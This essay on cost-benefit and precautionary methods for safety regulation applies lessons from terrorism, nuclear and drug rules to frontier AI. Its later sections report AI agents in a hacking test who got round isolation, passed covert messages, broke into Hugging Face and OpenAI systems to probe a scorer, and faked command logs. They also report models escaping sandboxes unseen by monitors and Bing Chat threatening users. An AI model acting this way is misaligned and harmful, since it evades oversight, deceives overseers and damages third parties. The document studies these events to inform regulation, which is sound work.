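| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb in a major port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States in the twelve years after 2001. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase in counterterrorism spending had probably been too large. A later calculation by the Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank, counts only lives saved as a benefit. If each life is valued at $15 million, domestic counterterrorism would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost, while terrorists were killing about a dozen people a year.

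A low death toll could also mean that the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart answer this by looking at 54 known cases of Islamist plots and attacks. Few of the plotters could have done close to $500 million in damage, and the authorities, who usually publicize their successes, never produced evidence of bigger plots.

That answer works for bombs and shootings but is weaker for the last row of the table. Anyone who thinks an undefended America would face a 3% yearly chance of a nuclear explosion in Manhattan can justify the whole $75 billion on that ground alone. Mueller and Stewart think such an attack is very unlikely. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they accused officials of focusing on worst cases and neglecting probability, but we can't tell from the plots on record how probable a nuclear attack is.

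Break-even analysis is more useful for single measures than for whole budgets. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which asking people to report suspicious packages reduced the risk by 60% at little cost, while searching bags at the entrances reduced it by 15% at great cost. Assessing the two together would hide that difference. They consider reinforced cockpit doors good value. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, they also examined a proposal to cut the government's budget for armed air marshals by three quarters, double its small budget for armed pilots, and add a second cockpit barrier to every US airliner for $13.5 million a year.

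### Giving safety the benefit of the doubt

Break-even analysis gives a dollar of cost the same weight as a dollar of benefit. British safety law deliberately doesn't. Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, an employer has had to take a practicable safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, turns this into a formula:

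**an employer may refuse a measure if cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor**

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, and the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 a year. Over the plant's 25-year life, the expected harm comes to £9,283, using British values from 2003. HSE treats 10 as about the highest likely factor by which to multiply that figure, so the company might have to spend up to £93,000 to remove the danger.

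No court has said what the factor should be, and HSE has no set formula for it. As a rule of thumb, nuclear inspectors have used up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

With any factor above 1, a company may have to accept a rule that costs more than its benefit. Of the four invented rules discussed earlier, rule 3 cost three times its benefit and rule 4 cost twenty times. With a factor of 10, a company would have to accept rule 3 but could still refuse rule 4. There is a reasonable case for this margin, because estimates for rare accidents can easily be wrong by a factor of three and the company making the estimate has a reason to play the danger down. But HSE also wants companies to use cautious inputs, and a company that applies the factor to cautious inputs has allowed for the same uncertainty twice.

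HSE's formula also counts only the company's costs and leaves out costs to the public, a weakness that would matter more for AI. If a regulator applied the formula to frontier models, it would leave out the harm to patients waiting for a delayed medicine.

Critics of British nuclear regulation say the test now only makes requirements stricter. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, found that regulators had tightened their targets without new evidence of danger. One target for public exposure to a nuclear site's radiation is 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than a hundredth of what the average person receives anyway. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose targets because typical doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed. During the approval of one reactor design, the developer added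 expensive filters that reduced the radiation dose from emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

Much of this happened because most companies argued their case in words instead of calculating costs and benefits, and many found it easier to add another safeguard than to dispute it with an inspector. The taskforce therefore wanted more cost-benefit analysis. It also wanted Parliament to replace the test of gross disproportion with one of proportionality, since a Supreme Court judge had called the stricter phrase an unjustified addition to the statute. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers chose instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. The nuclear regulator was revising its safety principles at the same time, with a final version due in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear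 industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*.

### Pricing extra life expectancy

A third method, the J-value (short for judgement value), compares what a safety measure costs with how much longer it lets people live. The South West Nuclear Hub's *J-Value Rating Service For Assessing Nuclear Safety Systems* defines it as

**J = spending on the measure ÷ the most that its gain in life expectancy would justify**

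A measure with a J-value below 1 is worth its cost. One with a J-value of 2 costs twice as much as society would normally spend for the same gain.

Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, applied this to people whom authorities relocated permanently or long-term. They found no justification for the long-term relocation of 160,000 people after Fukushima. At Chernobyl, the first relocation in 1986 was defensible for 26% to 62% of the roughly 115,000 people moved, and the later relocation of 220,000 wasn't defensible on health grounds. They concluded that governments should use relocation sparingly, if at all. The University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident* presented this as advice that few people, if any, should have to leave.

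The verdict applies to years away from home, not to the first days, when officials don't yet know where the radiation has gone. A J-value based on life expectancy also leaves out other reasons for leaving, such as a farmer's inability to sell food from contaminated land. Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson challenged the study, and the researchers responded in *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson* (2019).

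Still, the method can show that a precaution against a real danger went too far, which Hansen and Tickner's count of false alarms could not. It works for radiation because scientists can measure it and have studied its health effects for decades, but nobody can yet calculate how many days of life expectancy a safety test on a frontier model adds.

### A higher bar for changing old plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term "backfit" for a new demand on a nuclear plant that already has its permits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, as it stood in July 2026, normally requires the Commission to show that the change would substantially increase overall protection, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. The Commission's analysis can include the cost of shutting the plant during the work, its own staff time, and the possibility that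 a more complicated plant would be less safe.

This test is stricter than weighing cost against benefit. Suppose a new alarm would cost $10,000 and prevent $50,000 of expected harm. The alarm is worth more than it costs, but such a small gain is hardly substantial, so the Commission couldn't require it. If the Commission considered fifty such alarms one at a time, it couldn't require any of them.

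Britain and the United States also place the burden of proof differently. In Britain the company has to show that a measure is not worth taking, while in America the regulator has to show that a backfit is worth requiring. When nobody has good evidence, the measure tends to go ahead in Britain and to fail in America. Good evidence is scarce for AI, so the choice of who has to prove the case could decide more cases than the formula does.

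The American rule also has a large exception. If the Commission finds that a plant needs a change to provide adequate protection for the public, it must order the change whatever the cost. It can consider cost only when choosing between ways to provide that protection. The Commission also decides what "adequate" means, and it can raise the standard without passing the cost test. So the test limits requirements for safety beyond the adequate level, but it doesn't help decide what that level should be, which is the subject of most of the argument about frontier AI.

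### Two ways to be wrong about a drug

A drug regulator can approve a useless drug, whose side effects then harm patients without helping them, or reject one that works. Regulators usually guard against the first mistake by requiring that a useless drug have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing its trial, whatever the disease. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, calls the usual error rates arbitrary because they ignore how serious each mistake is.

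Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, put a price on both mistakes and looked for the trial that would do the least harm. Leaving out what happens during the trial itself, they minimise

**expected harm = (chance the drug is useless × chance of approving it × harm from side effects) + (chance it works × chance of refusing it × harm from going untreated)**

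The analysis assumes an even chance that a new drug works. It takes its measures of harm from American health statistics, on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). Side effects score 0.07, untreated pancreatic cancer 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. For a patient with pancreatic cancer, missing a drug that works is therefore about ten times as bad as taking one that doesn't. The full model also counts delay, because every extra person in the trial makes all other patients wait a little longer.

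The best threshold was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, eleven times as lenient as the usual 2.5%, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, about twice as strict. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% and 1.2–1.5%. The same regulator could therefore be too cautious about one disease and not cautious enough about another. Criticising regulators as too cautious or too lax without saying how bad the disease is is "uninformed and vacuous", according to the 2015 paper.

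The model treats the supply of drugs as fixed, but a lenient threshold might change it. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) warns that nearly all approvals could be false positives if the threshold exceeds the cost of a trial divided by the revenue from an approved drug. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval brings in $1 billion. At a 2.5% threshold, a company testing a drug it knows to be useless can expect $25 million in revenue, so it loses money on average. At 27.9% it can expect $279 million, so it would profit on average from testing every useless compound it owns, and new drugs would then have less than an even chance of working.

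The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (January 2026) covers statistics of this kind, including how to choose criteria for success. An AI regulator deciding whether to permit a model could make the same two mistakes. But regulators can withdraw a bad drug once it is seen to harm the people who take it, whereas a dangerous model could kill people who never used it, possibly before anyone could withdraw it.

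### The sum for an AI rule

Suppose a rule for frontier models costs the United States $10 billion a year, and the catastrophe it guards against would kill all 340 million Americans. At $12 million per statistical life, the loss would be $4,080 trillion. To break even, the rule has to cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 400,000, which is the cost divided by the loss. That would prevent 833 expected deaths a year, at a cost of $29 per American.

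If the government instead delays frontier AI, at a cost of $900 billion (about 3% of GDP) for each year of delay, the delay has to cut the yearly chance by about 1 in 4,500 to be worth it. That is 75,000 fewer expected deaths.

Neither figure includes people who die because a medicine arrives late. Each such death cancels one that the rule prevents, so the break-even point moves as follows:

| Lives lost each year to delayed medicine | Cut needed for the $10 billion rule | Cut needed for the $900 billion delay |
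|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 185,000 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | 1 in 320 |

Lost medicine matters most for the rule that looks cheap. If 10,000 people die because of lost medicine, the rule has to be thirteen times as effective to be worthwhile, while the delay has to be only slightly more effective. If a million die, the money hardly matters in either case. If AI would have prevented every death in the country, the delay would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 110, which is close to Barnett's 0.7 percentage points.

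Which row applies depends on the rule. A duty to report incidents delays no medicine, while a general halt might delay many, though nobody knows how many lives AI would save in a given year. The table also gives an 85-year-old patient's death the same weight as a child's. If patients lose ten years of life on average and people killed in a catastrophe lose forty, each medical death should count a quarter as much as a catastrophe death. A delay that causes 100,000 medical deaths would then need to cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 3,400 instead of 1 in 1,900.

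Under the other tests, the same $10 billion rule could be either required or rejected. A British regulator using a factor of 10 could require it even if it cut the risk by only 1 in 4 million. An American regulator following the backfit rule would probably have to drop it even at 1 in 400,000, because the gain is too small to count as substantial. The exception is if the regulator declared the $10 billion rule necessary for adequate protection, in which case it would not consider the cost. A cut of 1 in 400,000 adds just under an hour to the life expectancy of someone with forty years left.

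### Why cheap rules nearly always pass

If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, the $10 billion rule has to reduce that chance by only about one part in four thousand to justify its cost. No experiment or set of incident reports could detect such a small change, so nobody can disprove a supporter's claim that the rule achieves at least that much. A hundred such rules could each pass in the same way, at a total cost of $1 trillion a year.

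Opponents of a rule can also appeal to an effect too small to detect. If the rule sends a few researchers to a less careful country, or takes a safety team away from better work, it might raise the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 400,000. With $4,080 trillion at stake, the result depends on whether the rule slightly raises or slightly lowers that chance, which is what the two sides disagree about.

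Break-even analysis can still show that some expensive rules aren't worth their cost, because no rule can remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 can't justify the $900 billion delay, even if it would make AI perfectly safe. The test can rarely rule out cheaper measures. To reject the $10 billion rule on the same ground, someone would have to put the yearly chance below 1 in 400,000, and few people could be that confident.

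Supporters can make their claim easier to check by breaking it into steps. For example, a rule might make developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone would otherwise cause a catastrophe with AI help, and a 10% chance that they would use a model the rule covers. Suppose also that the test would find the danger 20% of the time, and that the developer would fix it in half of those cases. Multiplying these numbers gives a cut of 1 in 100,000 in the yearly chance of catastrophe, which would justify spending $10 billion a year but not $900 billion. All four numbers are invented, and the first would be hard to estimate more accurately. But testers could measure how often their tests find a known danger, and a regulator could record how often developers act on the results.

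Regulators can also compare a rule with other uses of the same money. If spending $10 billion on securing model weights would remove twice as much risk as a reporting scheme that costs the same, the government should secure the weights first, even if both are worth the money. This comparison doesn't show when to stop adding rules, but it requires only a ranking, which people may be able to agree on even when their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a thousand.

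### Small risks and large ones

The cheap AI rule costs each person $29 to avoid a 1 in 400,000 chance of death. Economists get figures like $12 million per life saved from choices about similarly small risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for a slightly more dangerous job, so the figure may be a fair guide here.

Valuing each death avoided at a fixed $12 million can't be right for large cuts in risk. At that rate, someone would pay $1,200 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying and $6 million to avoid a 50% chance, but hardly anyone has $6 million. For the whole country, removing a 10% yearly chance of everyone's death would be worth $408 trillion, which Americans couldn't pay because it is about fourteen times what they produce in a year.

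A value of life estimated from healthy workers could be too low for people who believe that AI will probably kill them. Few people would agree to die tomorrow for $12 million, and many wouldn't for any sum. People who already face a high chance of death may also give up nearly everything for slightly better odds of survival, since they are unlikely to live to spend their savings.

A catastrophe also differs from many separate deaths. When one person dies, their family and country go on. Nobody has observed what people pay to avoid everyone dying at once, and the closest evidence concerns much smaller disasters. Mueller and Stewart report that a study for the Department of Homeland Security recommended counting a life lost to terrorism as twice the usual value. They prefer to use the usual value and add the economic and psychological damage separately.

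These doubts matter more for the delay than for the $10 billion rule. If avoiding catastrophe were worth a tenth of the usual figure, the rule would have to cut the risk by 1 in 40,000 to justify its cost, and its supporters could still claim that it does. The delay would have to cut the risk by 1 in 450. If avoiding catastrophe were worth ten times the usual figure, a cut of only 1 in 45,000 would justify the delay.

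### Precaution or cost-benefit analysis?

Some legal scholars doubt that governments should decide about catastrophic AI risk by arithmetic at all. They disagree about what to do instead.

The law professor John McGinnis argued against prohibiting or heavily regulating AI in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He called the fear of uncontrollable machines overblown and said the United States couldn't regulate AI research without empowering the world's worst governments. He wanted the United States to fund research into AI that wouldn't endanger people. McGinnis wrote long before frontier models existed, but his point about rival countries doesn't depend on how capable the models are. If he is right that strict rules let a more dangerous country take the lead, those rules increase the risk, and they do more harm when more is at stake.

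Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments have a duty under international law to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious and irreversible harm. They stress that most experts who warn of extinction think nobody can rule it out but don't call it likely. For Druzin and colleagues, that possibility is enough to require action.

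The principle corrects a fault in cost-benefit analysis. An agency that can't quantify a danger may leave it out, which in effect treats its probability as zero. But a duty to act doesn't determine how much a government should do. A government might claim to have met that duty by making developers publish a safety plan or by banning frontier models. A "non-zero" risk can't settle the choice either, because never building advanced AI also carries one if Bostrom is right that AI could protect people from other dangerous technologies.

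Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, has objected for years to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Regulating and not regulating both carry risks, so a principle that forbids risky choices forbids both. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), though, he defends a qualified version for catastrophes. When nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, he thinks it can be reasonable to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, provided this doesn't mean giving up too much.

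Sunstein's version suits AI better than the strong one, but it is still hard to apply. A reporting duty makes catastrophe a little less likely but still possible, so the worst outcome is the same with or without the duty. A lasting worldwide ban comes closest to ruling out a catastrophe from AI, but it is also the most expensive policy and leaves people exposed to any disasters AI would have prevented.

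The two approaches differ less than they appear to, because both take cost into account. The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Sunstein's proviso about cost works in much the same way. Both allow the $10 billion rule. Applying either to the $900 billion delay requires judging whether 3% of GDP is too much, which depends on how much risk the delay removes.

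## Why is the turning point hard to see when disasters are rare?

To judge a safety rule, regulators need to know how much risk it removes. For common accidents, they can find out by counting. A city that lowers its speed limit can compare road deaths before and after. If it lowers the limit again and deaths stay the same, the second cut probably wasn't worth the slower journeys. Nobody can make that comparison for AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. A government that regulates too much and one that regulates too little may both see no catastrophe.

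### Two explanations for a quiet period

Suppose a government regulates frontier AI and four years pass without a catastrophe. Supporters conclude that the rules worked, and opponents conclude that the danger was imaginary. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should shift someone between two explanations:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under explanation 1 ÷ chance of the evidence under explanation 2)**

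If the danger never existed, four years without a disaster were certain. If it was real and the rules cut the risk to 0.1% a year, the chance of four such years was 99.6%. The first probability is only 1.004 times the second, so someone who started with even odds between the two cases should still have almost exactly even odds. Yet the government should repeal the rules in the first case and keep them in the second.

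Years without a disaster are stronger evidence against the explanation that the danger is real and the rules are useless than against the other two. If the risk is still 10% a year, the chance of four years without a disaster was 66%. Someone who began by giving each of the three explanations a one-third chance should now give about 25% to this one and about 38% to each of the others.

A few years without a catastrophe should change a regulator's mind about forecasts that one was likely soon. If a forecaster put the risk at 50% a year, four quiet years had only a 1 in 16 chance of happening, so they are strong evidence against the forecast. If the forecaster put it at 1% a year, the chance was 96%, and the same four years are almost no evidence against it. It would take about 230 quiet years to shift the odds tenfold from the 1% forecast towards a forecast of no risk. Testing the rules by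 repealing them would take just as long if the unregulated risk is 1% a year, and the test might end in the catastrophe.

### What four quiet years rule out

Statisticians can work out the highest risk that fits a clean record reasonably well. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* every year, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

**95% upper bound on the yearly risk = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

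With any risk above the bound, a record this clean would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance.

| Years without a catastrophe | Yearly risk ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 95% |
| 4 | above 53% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 30 | above 9.5% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 300 | above 1% |
| 13,500 | above 1 in 4,500 |

The roughly four years without a disaster since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 rule out, on their own, only a yearly risk above about 53%. Anyone who believes the risk is much lower must be relying on other evidence, although the record doesn't show that a 53% risk is likely. The last row gives the break-even point for the $900 billion delay discussed earlier. It would take 13,500 years without a disaster to show that the risk is too small to justify that delay.

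Even these bounds are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. If the risk instead doubles each year as models become more capable, four years without a disaster rule out only a risk above about 87% in the fourth year, and they rule out nothing for the fifth. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the same point by comparing the problem to financial markets, where past performance may not indicate future performance.

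Clean records have misled engineers about much simpler machines. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the same formula, nine successes rule out only a failure rate above 28% per launch.

### How nuclear regulators learn from near misses

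Reactor meltdowns are also too rare to count, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studies precursor events, incidents that could have become disasters had other safeguards also failed. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the process, which has five main steps:

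1. Plants report every failure of a safety function and every departure from their licence conditions, as the law requires.
2. Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports, of which it fully reviews 100 to 200 a year, and sets aside about 85% of them.
3. For the events that need detailed study, an analyst takes a computer model of the plant, marks the equipment that really failed as failed, and leaves everything else at its usual failure rate. The model contains event trees, which start from a mishap and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works.
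4. The model then gives the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged. If the plant was running normally when someone found the fault, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised that chance while it lasted.
5. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. At 1 in 1,000 it is a "significant precursor", and the NRC reports it to Congress.

In an invented example, a storm cuts off a reactor's outside power. The core is damaged only if both backup generators fail and the crew can't restore power in time. Each generator fails 1 time in 50, and the crew fails 1 time in 20. If one generator did fail that day, the chance of core damage was 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. If both had been in good order, it would have been 1 in 50,000. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cracked nozzles and a damaged reactor lid, and the NRC put the chance of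 core damage at 6 in 1,000.

The sum of these probabilities is the number of accidents that a period's incidents should have caused on average. Ten events that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident add up to 0.01 expected accidents. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) says the program's first analysis found 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 years of reactor operation. For 1980 and 1981 the estimate was 0.16 per 1,000. At that rate a fleet of 100 reactors would have an accident about every 60 years, so regulators would have needed generations to estimate the rate by counting accidents, instead of two years using incident reports.

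A simple count of incidents would be much less useful. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors in ten years, but two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. The NRC found no increase in precursors over the decade and took this as a sign that its oversight remained effective, but a flat trend would also fit oversight that is stricter than necessary. Precursors are more informative when a rule changes. If a regulator loosens a requirement and the total risk from precursors stays flat, the requirement probably did little to reduce risk.

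### What an AI version would need

The nuclear program could start quickly because the reports already existed. Inspectors permanently stationed at every plant would notice a missing report, and Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". An AI program would need equally complete reports, a shared definition of an incident, and criteria that stay the same long enough to show a trend. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage. Sattison adds that any such program has to overcome companies' worries about trade secrets and punishment for what they disclose.

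The program would also need event trees, and here AI is much further behind. Nuclear engineers broadly know how a core can melt. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that AI researchers usually express their uncertainty about catastrophes through stories and scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts can't yet list the catastrophes they would assign probabilities to. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios while an independent group estimates their likelihood and damage, much as insurers do. That would produce numbers that people could compare and criticise, but the numbers would still be judgments.

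Failure rates are also harder to estimate for AI safeguards. Nuclear analysts can estimate how often a pump fails because plants have tested pumps thousands of times, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls the evidence on how well AI safeguards work "severely limited". An AI agent that gets past one safeguard may also look for a way around the next, so an analyst can't simply multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards as in the generator example.

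### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest AI precursors so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. It gave tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that work on their own) a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents weren't supposed to have internet access or talk to each other, but they could install software from an internal store. Many of the exercises were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for each other in the store's directory names.

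OpenAI later let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The next day agents were running their own commands on its servers. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check how agents had obtained their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

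Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Over the next six days, agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened.

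Agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May and had reached the internet by 26 May. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know about the agents' message board. Anyone who relied on the company's incident reports would have seen two months without an incident. A period without reported incidents can therefore mean that the rules work, that there was no danger, or that nobody has noticed the trouble yet.

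### How close was it to something worse?

A nuclear analyst would ask which safeguards failed, which were left, and how likely those were to fail too. The agents' isolation and the block on internet access failed, and so, mostly, did the agents' own restraint. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. Some refused. Agents had also faked the record of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, so the written record was less reliable than it looked. The fakes METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people.

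Other safeguards existed but weren't switched on. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that its models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Both results suggest that OpenAI could stop a similar breach, but they are weaker evidence that it could stop a new kind of failure, because it improved its monitoring after seeing this one.

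Nobody has estimated the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. METR's inquiry didn't cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how effective the safeguards were, all of which a precursor analysis would need. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) quote this remark but regard the surge of media attention to extinction as a distraction from badly run experiments. Cotra's figure describes how close the incident felt to a takeover, not how likely a takeover was, and the remaining steps may be harder than the earlier ones.

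Whether the $900 billion delay is justified depends on the missing number, the chance that an incident like this becomes a catastrophe. Suppose ten such incidents happen every year. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, which is too low to justify the delay. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, the yearly risk is about 10%, and removing 1/450 of that risk would be enough to justify the delay. The July records don't show which chance is closer to the truth.

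Someone who put the chance of such a break-in during 2026 at 1% should now give much more credit to a rival who put it at 30%, because the break-in shifts the odds between their views thirtyfold in the rival's favor. An incident like this can change opinion much more than a year without one.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident, in which agents took action against real people during a hacking test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number means little without a measure of severity, because it could include two events that carry most of the risk,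 as in the nuclear data, or none. MacCarthy and Beier also point out that the summer's incidents happened during development and testing, so a reporting duty that starts when a model is released would have missed them.

The inquiry shows how far AI is from the nuclear system. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled it. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and could remove confidential material, although METR says it mentioned any important omissions. METR also admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum post of the report, wanted investigators to have the access and independence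 of the US board that investigates transport accidents. METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Models that are harder to watch

A precursor program works only if somebody notices the precursors. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people catch misbehaving models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

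*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives some figures on how well AI models can evade monitoring. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't detect steps the model doesn't write down. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

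Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. That rate may not apply to deployed models, because AISI tested an early version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

If monitoring weakens, recorded incidents can fall while actual incidents rise. Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year and monitors catch 85% of them, so the regulator records 85. If 150 happen the next year and monitors catch 55%, the regulator records about 83. It may then loosen a rule as the danger grows. To avoid this mistake, regulators would also have to measure the detection rate, for example by planting known misbehaviour and checking how often the monitors find it.

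### Visible victims and invisible patients

The harm a rule causes is hard to see for a different reason. If an AI system causes an accident that kills 60 people, reporters can name the victims and a legislature can question the official who allowed it. If a rule delays a medicine that would have saved 600 people, nobody knows who they were, and their families don't know that the rule contributed to their deaths. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to be too cautious. Drug regulators face the same temptation when they weigh the risk of approving a harmful drug against the risk of rejecting a beneficial one.

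But the people a good safety rule saves are just as invisible. When disasters are rare, the most visible people affected by a rule are often the developers who must comply with it, and they have an interest in reporting high costs and low risks. They also hold most of the evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could be used against them in court. A company that follows such advice has less evidence of danger to report, even if the danger is real.

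There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Developers probably have more influence while nothing is going wrong, and visible victims have more after an accident. A government could then regulate too little for years and too much soon after an accident.

### Must the evidence come first?

Some people would avoid both errors by requiring strong evidence for new rules, and Casper and colleagues collect several examples. In 2024 members of Congress objected to a California bill on frontier models because there was little scientific evidence that such models cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary software. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AGI disaster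 aren't meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the risk can't be estimated from the record, as the 53% bound shows, but the record is also not enough to show that the risk is low. If regulators may act only on strong evidence, while companies decide what evidence to release, regulators may never get the evidence they need to act.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on some use. But their main argument is that it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as a duty to register a model or report an incident, because these rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments and whistleblower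 protections. They also warn that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and they also call for incident reporting. Casper and colleagues complain that the group gives regulators no specific role in that reporting. They also object that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies, which is a good reason to check the group's argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

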